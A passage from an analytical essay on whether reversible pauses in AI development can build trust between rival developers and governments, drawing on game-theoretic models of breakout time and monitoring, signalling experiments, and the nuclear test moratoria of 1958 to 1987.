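Schelling also noted that steps taken in a crisis to prepare for the worst can alarm the other side. He thought they should be either unnoticeable or so visible that the other side could see when nobody was taking them. Similarly, a paused AI developer that keeps its training software up to date and rehearses a restart can respond to cheating faster, but its rival may think the developer is about to cheat.

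### From breakout time to response window

Breakout time is the time a side needs, once it abandons restraint, to reach the capability it had given up. The term became widely known through the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, where it meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials put this at two or three months. The deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stocks to keep it at a year or more.

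Iran kept thousands of centrifuges and all its expertise, so its restraint was reversible. The other governments did not have to trust its intentions, as long as inspectors would notice a breach and a breakout time of a year was long enough to act. Their concessions were also reversible, since the deal allowed United Nations sanctions to return quickly. But a long breakout time could not stop a party from leaving openly, as the United States did in 2018.

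Some advocates of an AI pause would likewise set its ceiling far enough below the first dangerous level that a skilled, well-funded team would need two or three years to get from permitted systems to dangerous ones. The margin is wide because AI progress is hard to predict, and a gap estimated at three years might turn out to be one year. Existing models also speed up work on their successors, so a ceiling only slightly below the danger level could leave much less time than it seems to. If researchers found more efficient training methods, the ceiling would have to come down.

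A long breakout time is of little use to a rival that detects cheating late or restarts slowly. If a cheater needs 12 months to break out, and its rival takes seven to notice and two to restart, the rival has only three months to decide what to do. The rival cares more about this response window than the breakout time, and it can lengthen the window by monitoring better or by keeping its own programme ready to restart.

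Lawful exit also affects whether countries join an agreement. Finke expects governments to change their views on AI faster than on most other subjects, and to prefer agreements with a plausible way out. A government without one would be more likely to break the rules. Finke proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, as the United States did when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. But Finke would omit this withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

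Finke warns that if a pause has a fixed end date, developers who expect no renewal will spend the last months preparing to restart. In the repeated game, if both sides know which period is the last, both cheat in it because there is no later period in which to be punished. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so both cheat from the start. A real chance of renewal helps to prevent this because neither side can be sure which period is the last.

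### Gan's agreement clock

In the repeated game, the time needed to respond is fixed. Gan's model has a leading country, a follower six months behind and a proposed joint pause of 36 months. There the response time varies, because the longer both countries have paused, the faster the follower can close the gap.

Copying the leader's discoveries closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research does the rest. Gan gives a formula for a simplified case in which the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed. If copying initially contributes u times as much progress as its own research, the time to catch up is

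(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

times the original lead. When u is 3.9, this comes to 2, which turns a six-month lead into a 12-month catch-up.

Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project rather than deriving it from the model. The project put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan then worked out how much copying this would imply. The AI Futures Project uses its estimate to argue that the United States could slow down alone for a while, since it "can speed up again to stay ahead" if China were about to become dominant.

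In a joint pause, both countries stop capability research but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. If a follower has four times the compute after a year and then cheats, it can do its own research twice as fast as at the start.

Gan then adds monitoring. Inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m per month, so the chance that they find it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from an advance that goes unanswered, 1.0 from an open race, and 0.6 from waiting while the other side advances. A country that complies gets 2.5 for certain, while one that cheats gets 1.0 if it is caught in time and 3.2 if it isn't. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

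Inspectors have to work harder to reach 32% when the window is shorter. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At that limit, inspectors need at least 6.89 months to reach 32%. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Findings per month needed to deter it | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
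|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The follower is still as far behind as it was on the first day. Gan calls this the agreement's clock.

Some changes to the example move the date a long way.

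| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

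By month 31.8, the time left in the pause is as short as the time the follower needs to catch up. The leader would therefore restart on schedule before a new secret advance could overtake it. Gan's game no longer applies at that point, so month 31.8 is not when cooperation would break down.

Each month of delay in restarting ends cooperation about four months sooner, which gives a rough measure of what reversibility is worth. By the same arithmetic, a leader that needed more than about five months to restart could not support the agreement even on the first day. A leader that dismantled its data centres to show good faith would make cheating more attractive to the follower. If both countries dismantled theirs, the follower would also need longer to catch up, and the result could be better or worse, because the agreement depends on how quickly each side can respond compared with how quickly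 the other can break out.

### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

The window shrinks because compute grows, but the dates depend on inputs that Gan chose. Gan assumes a rate of compute growth and fixes the leader's window at 12 months. If the leader's secret programme also sped up as compute grew, and a 12-month advance were decisive, cooperation would end at month 12.4. The values that governments attach to survival and strategic control are illustrative, and Gan acknowledges that they are not based on evidence. The cost of monitoring in the model is also not an estimate of what inspections would cost.

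The game models the two countries' decisions at a single review date, not over repeated renewals, and assumes that every finding is true and public. Gan thinks that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier and that false alarms could make it harder.

The 32% standard is also lower than many governments would accept. It removes the incentive to cheat if the other government calculates as Gan assumes, but a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. To catch 90% of attempts within 12 months, inspectors would need about 0.19 findings a month, which would cost each country 5.2 to protect a gain of 1.5. If the countries spent the most they were willing to, the chance of detection at the start of the pause would be 49%. A government that does not trust the other side to respond to incentives would find this alarming.

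Similar rivals have less time, since a follower with the leader's compute that relied only on its own research would catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement with such a follower could not begin at the baseline cost of monitoring, but it could if monitoring cost half as much. This is a serious limitation because some estimates of the American lead are small.

### When one secret advance is enough

The ability to resume deters cheating only if a rival that resumes can still catch up. Suppose that, in the repeated game, a cheater has some chance of gaining a permanent advantage before its rival responds. If it succeeds, it gets 5 in every period; if it fails, both sides race. Even very patient developers would cheat if the chance of success were above 50%. If permanent advantage were worth 20 a period, they would cheat if the chance were above about 11%.

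The danger is especially great in a long pause during which compute keeps growing. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends such a pause under the name Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They restrict software improvements and let AI advance mainly through more compute. They pause in 2035, when AI is at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

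*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, examines what would happen if the deal collapsed. It compares the accumulated compute to dry wood stored in a city threatened by fire. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040. Companies would also have discovered algorithms that they were forbidden to use, and a cheater could adopt them almost at once.

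A government that takes a month to confirm a violation and another month to restart would then be far too late. Fearing this, it could also cheat first, much as Schelling's disarmed states would hurry to rearm.

The AI Futures Project recognises the problem and proposes a scheme it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop unless they kept receiving permission from the other. If either side cheated, the other would withhold permission and destroy the data centres. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, lists "make progress reversible" among the four principles of Plan A. This means being able to remove the compute built since the deal, which would return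 both countries closer to their earlier position. A threat to resume training would leave that compute in place.

Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the destruction. As in nuclear deterrence, each side would have a reason to hold back, even after the other cheated, because it could lose its own data centres in retaliation. China would also lose ground to the United States. Under Plan A it would have more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but only about a tenth as much if both were left with the older chips they had kept in storage. Destroying chip factories and robots as well, to stop the cheater from rebuilding, would wipe out much of the physical economy. A president who had not negotiated the deal might hesitate for several days, which could be too long.

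The AI Futures Project puts a secret project's chance of victory below 10% in its scenario and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A reader commenting on the group's blog objects that China might join the deal and cheat anyway, since the deal would slow America down whether or not the secret project succeeded. The repeated game suggests a further reason for caution, because a 10% chance of victory is too low to tempt a patient cheater if permanent advantage is worth 20 a period, but high enough if it is worth 30.

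Overtaking the leader need not be decisive, however. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. The follower passes the point where the leader stopped, but then it has nobody to copy and its own research is slow. The leader is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, in month 39.6. In this example, a secret advance is dangerous only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do lasting harm.

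### When resuming is too dangerous to threaten

Even a country with enough time might decide not to resume. In Gan's main example it would resume, because an open race is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But that example assumes that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. In the scenario from which Gan took many of the other inputs, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower advance than race, so the follower has no reason to fear a response, however good the monitoring is.

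Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes believable. The countries can then sustain cooperation until month 10.4. If a race instead carries a much lower risk of 28%, the countries gain so little from avoiding it that, at the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

This is awkward for sincere advocates of a pause, because the more convincingly a government argues that racing would be disastrous, the less its rival has to fear that it will race. To deter cheating by threatening to race, a government has to persuade its rival that it would take a risk it publicly calls unacceptable. It could instead threaten sanctions or chip export restrictions, which would not require it to train a more dangerous model.

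### Good conduct under threat

When the threat to resume works, sincere and opportunist developers behave the same way. In the repeated game, a patient opportunist holds back as long as its rival can respond quickly, because cheating would leave it worse off. The rival can safely continue the pause, but it learns almost nothing about whether the other developer is sincere by watching it comply. In Kydd's model, by contrast, restraint can reveal sincerity because an opportunist would have done better by racing.

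The difference matters once the response window closes. An opportunist in Gan's example might comply for 18 months because inspectors would probably catch cheating often enough to make it unprofitable. If its rival treated those months as proof of good intentions and relaxed the inspections, the opportunist would lose its reason to comply. Compliance would be better evidence of sincerity if it continued when a party knew its rival could not respond.

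Keeping the ability to restart is equally ambiguous, because a sincere developer that wants to respond to cheating and an opportunist that plans to cheat would both keep their chips ready. To deter cheating with that ability, a developer must also make its restraint conditional on what others do. A developer that promises to pause regardless of its competitors has given up the threat to restart, even if it keeps all its chips. Anthropic's offer to stop if other leading developers verifiably stop too would preserve that threat, but Anthropic and its competitors would have to be able to see whether each other had stopped.

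## Experiments on how people read conciliatory signals

The models described so far assume that receivers draw the right conclusions from what they see. Political scientists and psychologists have tested whether people do, mostly by having students play simple games or asking survey respondents to judge a dispute.

An experiment on pauses would ideally vary how much the sender gives up separately from how easily the sender can undo the gesture. Most experimenters have varied only how much the sender gives up. Their results can show whether a gesture is more persuasive when the sender gives up more, but not whether people would trust it more if it were harder to undo.

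### A test of Kydd's model

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round game at a Purdue University laboratory. For each game, a computer paired players at random and assigned each one to be sincere or an opportunist. Players knew their own type and the chance that the other player was sincere, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. In the second round, players earned $1 for the outcome their type liked best and nothing for holding back when the other player did not. First-round payments ranged from one-fifth to twice the second-round amounts. Between rounds, players guessed each other's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

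A player who held back in the first round could race in the second without penalty, so every gesture was completely reversible. Yoder and Haynes varied only how much a player risked by making one. This makes their experiment more relevant to a pause than most.

When the first round mattered a fifth as much as the second, sincere players made slightly under 60% of the gestures of restraint. The chance of meeting a sincere player averaged one-half across the three settings, so restraint at these stakes was weak evidence of sincerity. When the first round mattered twice as much as the second, sincere players made nearly 85% of the gestures. Players' trust also rose more after a gesture of restraint when the first round mattered more.

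But sincere players also became less willing to hold back as the stakes rose. Pairs of sincere players both held back in the second round most often when the first round mattered 0.6 times as much as the second, and even then they did so only a little over 40% of the time. With a two-thirds chance that the other player was sincere, the rate peaked at 54%, although the theory predicted 100%. With a one-third chance, sincere pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. Kydd proved that mistrustful parties can always find a suitable gesture, but in the laboratory many players were too mistrustful to try one.

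Some of this pessimism cost the players money. At the highest level of trust, with the first round worth 0.6 times the second, a sincere player could expect $0.91 from holding back in the first round and $0.65 from racing. In the situations where holding back made sense, sincere players still raced 43.4% of the time. Those who raced were also worse at judging others, guessing the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who held back. After seeing the other player hold back, they raised their estimate of the chance that the player was sincere by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who had held back themselves. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people tend to assume the worst, and that a dangerous situation does not make everyone do so.

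This is fairly good evidence that restraint can be informative even when it isn't binding, provided the player holding back gives up enough. But the conditions were favourable, because players knew for certain whether the other had held back, whereas a government may not know whether a rival has stopped training. The game also ended after two rounds, so a player who lost out in the second could not respond. The experiment therefore leaves out most of the deterrent value of being able to resume.

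### Which kinds of cost people notice

Yoder and Haynes tested one kind of sacrifice, whereas Quek compared all four of his cost mechanisms. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They read that Country X, in a territorial dispute with Country Z, had threatened war unless Z withdrew. Quek randomly assigned each person to one mechanism and to a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

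| Mechanism | Average score at no cost | At a cost of 2 | At a cost of 10 | What changed as the cost rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | The sacrifice |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | The penalty for backing down |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | The sacrifice |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | Both |

A cost of 10 raised the average score by 0.85 points when X had already sunk it and by 0.46 when X would incur it only by breaking its word. Both increases were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but the 0.35-point increase for installment costs was not. Reducible costs produced the largest increase, 1.84 points, and were the only mechanism for which even a cost of 2 made the threat more credible.

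Scores improved four times as much with reducible costs as with tied hands because participants were so sceptical of the costless threat in the reducible-costs experiment. At a cost of 10, the two scores were almost the same. In the costless version of every experiment, X bore no cost whatever it did, so the four scores should have been about the same. They ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, presumably because the wording differed.

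The weak result for installments is discouraging because most of the cost of a pause comes in that form. But Quek told participants that X would pay the full amount over time and didn't suggest that X could stop paying, whereas a paused developer can stop by resuming work. Quek leaves it to later experiments to vary how long the installments last and whether the sender might abandon them. Such an experiment would come much closer to testing a reversible pause.

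A small gesture may be no better than none. For every mechanism except reducible costs, the score fell slightly when the cost rose from 0 to 2. None of these falls was statistically significant alone, and together they narrowly missed the usual threshold. Quek links the pattern to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to send a larger one. A company that paused for two weeks might likewise draw attention to its reluctance to pause for six months.

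The experiments on tied hands and reducible costs offer some indirect evidence about reversibility, because in both, a higher cost made it more expensive for X to go back on its word. They suggest that a developer could make its pause more believable by agreeing to forfeit something if it resumed early. But the penalty for reversing a decision is different from the time needed to reverse it. One developer might be able to restart within a week but forfeit a large deposit, while another might need a year and forfeit nothing. Quek's participants did not compare cases like these.

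### Mismatches between senders and receivers

Participants in those surveys only judged signals. In Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), people also sent them, in games played for money. Quek randomly made some senders more resolved than others and let all senders add a sunk cost to a threat. In theory, only resolved senders would pay, so receivers should have treated payment as proof of resolve. Resolved senders did pay more often, but receivers were just as likely to back down without the payment as with it. Threats that cost nothing deterred 51% of receivers in an online version of the game and 56% in a laboratory version at MIT.

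The cost in these games was only 2 on the same scale of 0 to 10. The result is consistent with Quek's later surveys, in which a sunk cost of 2 did not help but a cost of 10 did, so it does not show that receivers ignore large sacrifices. It suggests that a modest pause could be a sound indicator of sincerity and still fail to impress rivals, who may hardly take the developer's lost progress into account.

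Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, found that recipients trusted a promise more often when it had taken the sender more effort to make, although the senders of these promises were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked them directly, recipients did not say they expected promises that took more effort to be more reliable. Perhaps they felt they owed something to a person who had made an effort. If so, a rival could reciprocate a pause without having concluded that the sender was sincere, and an opportunist could exploit this.

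Quek's games and Bradley's experiment both varied the cost of the signal, but neither compared promises that were easy to break with ones that were hard to break.

### How prior beliefs filter a signal

People can also interpret the same signal differently because of their prior beliefs. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with decision-makers from the Israeli Knesset and compared them with the public. Both sunk costs and tied hands made a country seem more resolved to leaders and the public. But leaders varied considerably in how credible they found the signals. Their general outlook on foreign policy helped explain this variation, but their level of military or political experience did not.

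Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) studied reassurance in *The Price of Peace*, using two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals most changed the minds of people who had needed reassurance least, and the public was more divided after receiving the same information than before. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's outlook and dismiss evidence that doesn't.

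Seeing the same pause can widen the gap between two people's estimates of a rival's sincerity. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival developer is sincere, and that 30% of opportunists would pause. If sincere developers always pause, seeing a pause should raise the official's estimate to 83%. A more suspicious colleague starts at 20% and thinks that 90% of opportunists would pause, so that estimate rises only to 22%. The gap between them grows from 40 percentage points to about 62.

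Both officials' arithmetic is sound, but they disagree about what an opportunist would do. The suspicious official has a reasonable argument when a pause is easy to end, because an opportunist would risk less by joining it. Iran's restraint was also reversible, so it was open to the same objection. But *The Price of Peace* is about how people's outlooks affect their reading of costly signals, so it cannot show how many sceptics a harder-to-reverse deal would have won over.

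A sender's record may help overcome these doubts. Patell and Guest cite 2021 work by Cebul and colleagues indicating that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more credible. If so, a pause by a developer that has kept earlier promises would reassure rivals more than a pause by one with no record. The developer with the good record would also have more to lose by ending its pause early.

People also seem to find hostile acts easier to believe than friendly ones. *Quick on the Draw* describes a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents accepted it as credible evidence of aggression when a foreign state mobilised a small proportion of its army, but did not see it as conciliatory when the state removed even a large proportion. The experiment varied the size and direction of the troop movements but not how quickly the soldiers could return.

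If people judge AI developers in the same way, ending a pause could reduce trust by more than starting it had increased it. A company that paused for three months and then resumed on schedule might leave its competitors more suspicious than if it had never paused. The company could reduce this risk by announcing the end date at the start, so that nobody mistook the resumption for a broken promise.

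Most of this research used American participants, but Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, surveyed people in both China and the United States. In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to defend itself, another sees them as a threat and responds, and both end up less secure. The researchers found signs of the thinking behind this spiral in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. Encouraging people to take the other side's perspective changed the policies they preferred, often towards escalation.

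The experiment gives some reason to doubt that empathy alone would reassure Beijing, though American advocates of a pause sometimes suppose that understanding Washington's motives would do so. But the experiment did not involve AI, and Chinese statements about American proposals in 2026 are more direct evidence.

### Osgood's graduated steps

If a suspicious rival dismisses one gesture, the sender can try a series of them. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed this as a way out of the Cold War. He called the method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

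One side first announces that it intends to reduce tension. It then announces a small concession, invites the other side to respond however it chooses, and carries out the concession on schedule whatever the response. The other side should be able to verify each step. If it does nothing, the initiator makes further small concessions for a while. If it reciprocates, the next steps can be larger and riskier. If it tries to take advantage, the initiator retaliates in proportion and then returns to conciliation. Commentators often cite President Kennedy's 1963 pledge on nuclear testing as an example of this strategy.

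Throughout, the initiator keeps the means to retaliate. Osgood did not regard this as a defect in the signal, because a government that can still defend itself can risk making the first move without knowing how its rival will respond, and can continue for longer if the response is slow.

GRIT is probably the most developed argument for restraint that is reversible by design, and an AI developer could follow it quite closely. The developer might announce a three-month halt, let outsiders check that training had stopped, and offer a longer halt if a competitor did something comparable. The chips it kept would correspond to the weapons retained in Osgood's plan. Anthropic's conditional offer differs because GRIT's initiator takes the first step without waiting for anyone else.

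In a 1978 review in *Psychological Bulletin*, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold found laboratory support for most of the proposal's steps. Much of the research used repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which a player always does better in a single round by not cooperating. Participants often faced an opponent whose moves the experimenter had planned in advance. They cooperated more when the opponent announced an intention to cooperate, and trusted the opponent more after repeated conciliatory moves. Keeping the two sides roughly equal in power helped protect the conciliatory side from exploitation.

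A player who cooperates in one round of such a game can stop in the next, so these concessions were as reversible as those in Yoder and Haynes's laboratory. People responded to them, which is further evidence that reversible restraint can build trust, at least when the sender announces it, repeats it and does what it said it would. The games do not show whether irreversible concessions would have worked better.

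The experiments also leave the patient opportunist unaddressed. A scripted opponent keeps cooperating because the experimenter wants it to, but a real opportunist could follow Osgood's steps for as long as they were small. As in Kydd's model, the early steps would have to be large enough that an opportunist would be unwilling to take them.

### From participants to governments

Findings from students and survey respondents may apply to policymakers better than one would expect. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, analysed 162 pairs of experimental results, each comparing political elites with ordinary people, and found that political scientists overstate the difference between them. Yoder and Haynes add that if policymakers reason more carefully than students, they should behave more as Kydd predicts, so reassurance might work better between governments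 than in the laboratory.

But officials seldom decide alone, and groups seem harder to persuade. Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues found in *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025) that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed them less after receiving new information. First impressions could matter more than any later signal. Three earlier group experiments by some of the same researchers found no sign that discussion removes hawkish biases. For example, groups were just as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it.

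Real situations also contain far more information than experiments do. Quek left out his countries' names, history and relative strength so that participants would focus on the cost. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues found that adding context to a survey experiment weakens the effects it measures. Officials who assess a real pause will know about the developer's past promises, its finances and its government's other policies, so the cost of the pause may influence them less than it influenced Quek's participants.

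The stakes were also much lower in the experiment. Each round of Yoder and Haynes's game was worth at most $2 to a player, and anyone who misjudged an opponent could try again with a new one a few minutes later. A government that wrongly trusts a rival's pause may not get a second chance. Officials might therefore weigh the evidence more carefully than the students did, or they might assume the worst more readily.

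None of these experiments concerns AI, but it would not be hard to design one that tests a pause in AI development that the sender can quickly end. Researchers could tell participants that a rival had stopped training, and vary the months of progress it had given up and the time it would need to restart. They could ask whether participants thought the rival was sincere and, separately, whether they would pause too. It would also be useful to vary how quickly the participants' own side could restart, since a faster restart should make it safer to match the pause but give participants no information about the rival.

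Most of the signalling experiments concern threats. Quek's participants and the Knesset members judged whether a country would fight, and Yoder and Haynes listed only two earlier experiments on reassurance. If Americans believe hostile signals more readily than friendly ones, as *Quick on the Draw* suggests, a pause would probably gain less credibility than an equally costly threat did in Quek's surveys.

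## Weapons moratoria and dismantlement compared

Experimenters have not compared gestures that are easy to undo with gestures that are hard to undo, but governments have made both kinds during arms races. They have stopped testing weapons while keeping the laboratories and test sites, and they have destroyed weapons or moved them away from a border. In some well-documented cases, rivals believed the pause and dismissed the destruction, the opposite of what one would expect. The Soviet government told its weapons scientists that the American germ weapons programme had continued after the United States destroyed its stockpile, yet the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to a treaty after the United States made a revocable promise on nuclear testing.

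A rival can also believe a gesture and still decline to return it, so what it concluded and what it did can differ.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It kept its bombs, its designers and its test sites. Designers needed test explosions to make warheads lighter and more powerful, so a halt would slow the arms race without anyone giving up a weapon. Of the historical cases, this one most resembles a pause in AI training.

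The offer was well timed for Moscow. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, points out that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to start one. President Eisenhower complained to Khrushchev that the promise came in "bold headlines" and the right to resume "in small type". He went ahead with the American series and had the Atomic Energy Commission add tests in case he announced a pause afterwards.

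The deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, thought a halt to nuclear testing would harm the United States militarily, while Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, thought it would preserve the American lead. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to study how a ban could be monitored. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year, starting on 31 October.

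Both sides then hurried to test while they could. Moscow carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in the first days of November, after the halt was supposed to have begun. Eisenhower overlooked the last two. At first, neither side gave up much by observing the moratorium, because each had fresh data to analyse.

The testing halt became more of a burden later. Time magazine reported in 1959 that it was seriously hindering American research on compact weapons with less fallout. Eisenhower extended the halt to the end of the year over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. When the extension ran out, he declared that the United States was free to test but would continue to abstain. The moratorium lasted another 20 months on those terms, although it was not entirely clear which experiments it ruled out. In October 1959 Eisenhower had approved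 experiments with a nuclear yield of less than one pound of TNT.

Verification caused most of the trouble. After analysing their own underground tests from the autumn of 1958, American scientists told Eisenhower that monitors could reliably detect explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. Washington therefore wanted many inspections on Soviet soil, and Moscow would accept very few. Burr and Montford add that the new American analysis was mistaken and that the Geneva experts had understated the difficulty by less than it suggested. Khrushchev wanted to keep inspectors out because, he wrote in his memoirs, they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Soviet secrecy thus made Washington worry about cheating, even though its purpose was at least partly to hide weakness.

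In April 1961 American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviets had probably not cheated by testing in secret, because exposure would have done them too much political damage. This judgement rested on Soviet incentives rather than sincerity, and it gave little comfort about the future. A month later Robert Komer, a White House aide, wrote that the strongest military argument for resuming tests was the growing risk of secret Soviet testing, rather than anything the United States would gain from its own tests.

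President Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna that June. Khrushchev threatened Western access to Berlin and insisted on no more than three inspections a year. On his return, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the talks so that the Soviets would seem to blame. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recommended preparing to test in July. On 8 August, according to the Office of the Historian's *August 1961*, the national security adviser requested a standby plan for resuming tests.

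The Soviets resumed testing first, announcing the decision on 30 August and setting off a bomb two days later. Khrushchev blamed Western threats of war over Germany (Realtime1960s, *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*). Kennedy complained that the Soviets had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation" (Realtime1960s, *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*).

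The United States began testing underground on 15 September. McDonnell cites historians who found this series of little technical use because the laboratories had assembled it at short notice and had not instrumented it well. Kennedy waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. A country that can restart within two weeks may therefore still be far behind one that has spent months preparing. The same could be true of an AI developer that has its chips running again but has not planned a useful training run.

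The moratorium lasted 34 months, through a change of president and the shooting down of an American spy plane over the Soviet Union. It persuaded neither government that the other meant well, and its end left American officials wary of another. In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to the secretary of state opposing any new moratorium without controls.

### Kennedy's pledge of June 1963

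In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he said. He also announced new talks in Moscow, and said that the declaration could not replace a treaty but that he hoped it would help bring one about.

Kennedy gave up less than Eisenhower had. The United States kept testing underground and had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn. Nobody dismantled anything, and Kennedy could have withdrawn the pledge with another speech.

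Khrushchev called Kennedy's June 1963 address the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt", according to Burr and Montford. Until that spring he had flatly rejected any ban that left out underground tests. By late July negotiators had agreed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August, eight weeks after the speech.

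The pledge is the usual illustration of Osgood's graduated steps and the best historical example of a revocable promise that a rival quickly reciprocated. But it may not have been what changed Khrushchev's mind, because much the same treaty had been available to him for four years. Eisenhower had offered a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Khrushchev called it "deceptive to the world". The United States tried again in 1961 and 1962, without success.

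By the time Kennedy gave his speech in 1963, circumstances had changed and Khrushchev already had reasons to sign the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, were exchanging secret messages. The two superpowers had just carried out more than 200 tests between them in two years. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which was working on its first bomb. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate Beijing as the government that would not cooperate.

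The limited ban also avoided the problem of inspections, which had ruined the earlier talks. A nuclear explosion in the open air scatters radioactive debris across borders, so each side could check the other without sending inspectors. The negotiators had made the ban easy to check by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to detect. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons, because it made underground testing routine.

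Both countries kept the ability to change course. The treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on conditions that included staying ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly. Neither superpower has tested in the atmosphere since, so keeping the means to restart did not prevent lasting restraint. It may also have made the treaty acceptable to the American military.

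### Gorbachev's test moratorium of 1985 to 1987

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests, including underground ones, from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda, and Time called the freeze "rather self-serving". Over the next year and a half, the United States carried out more than 20 nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union carried out none.

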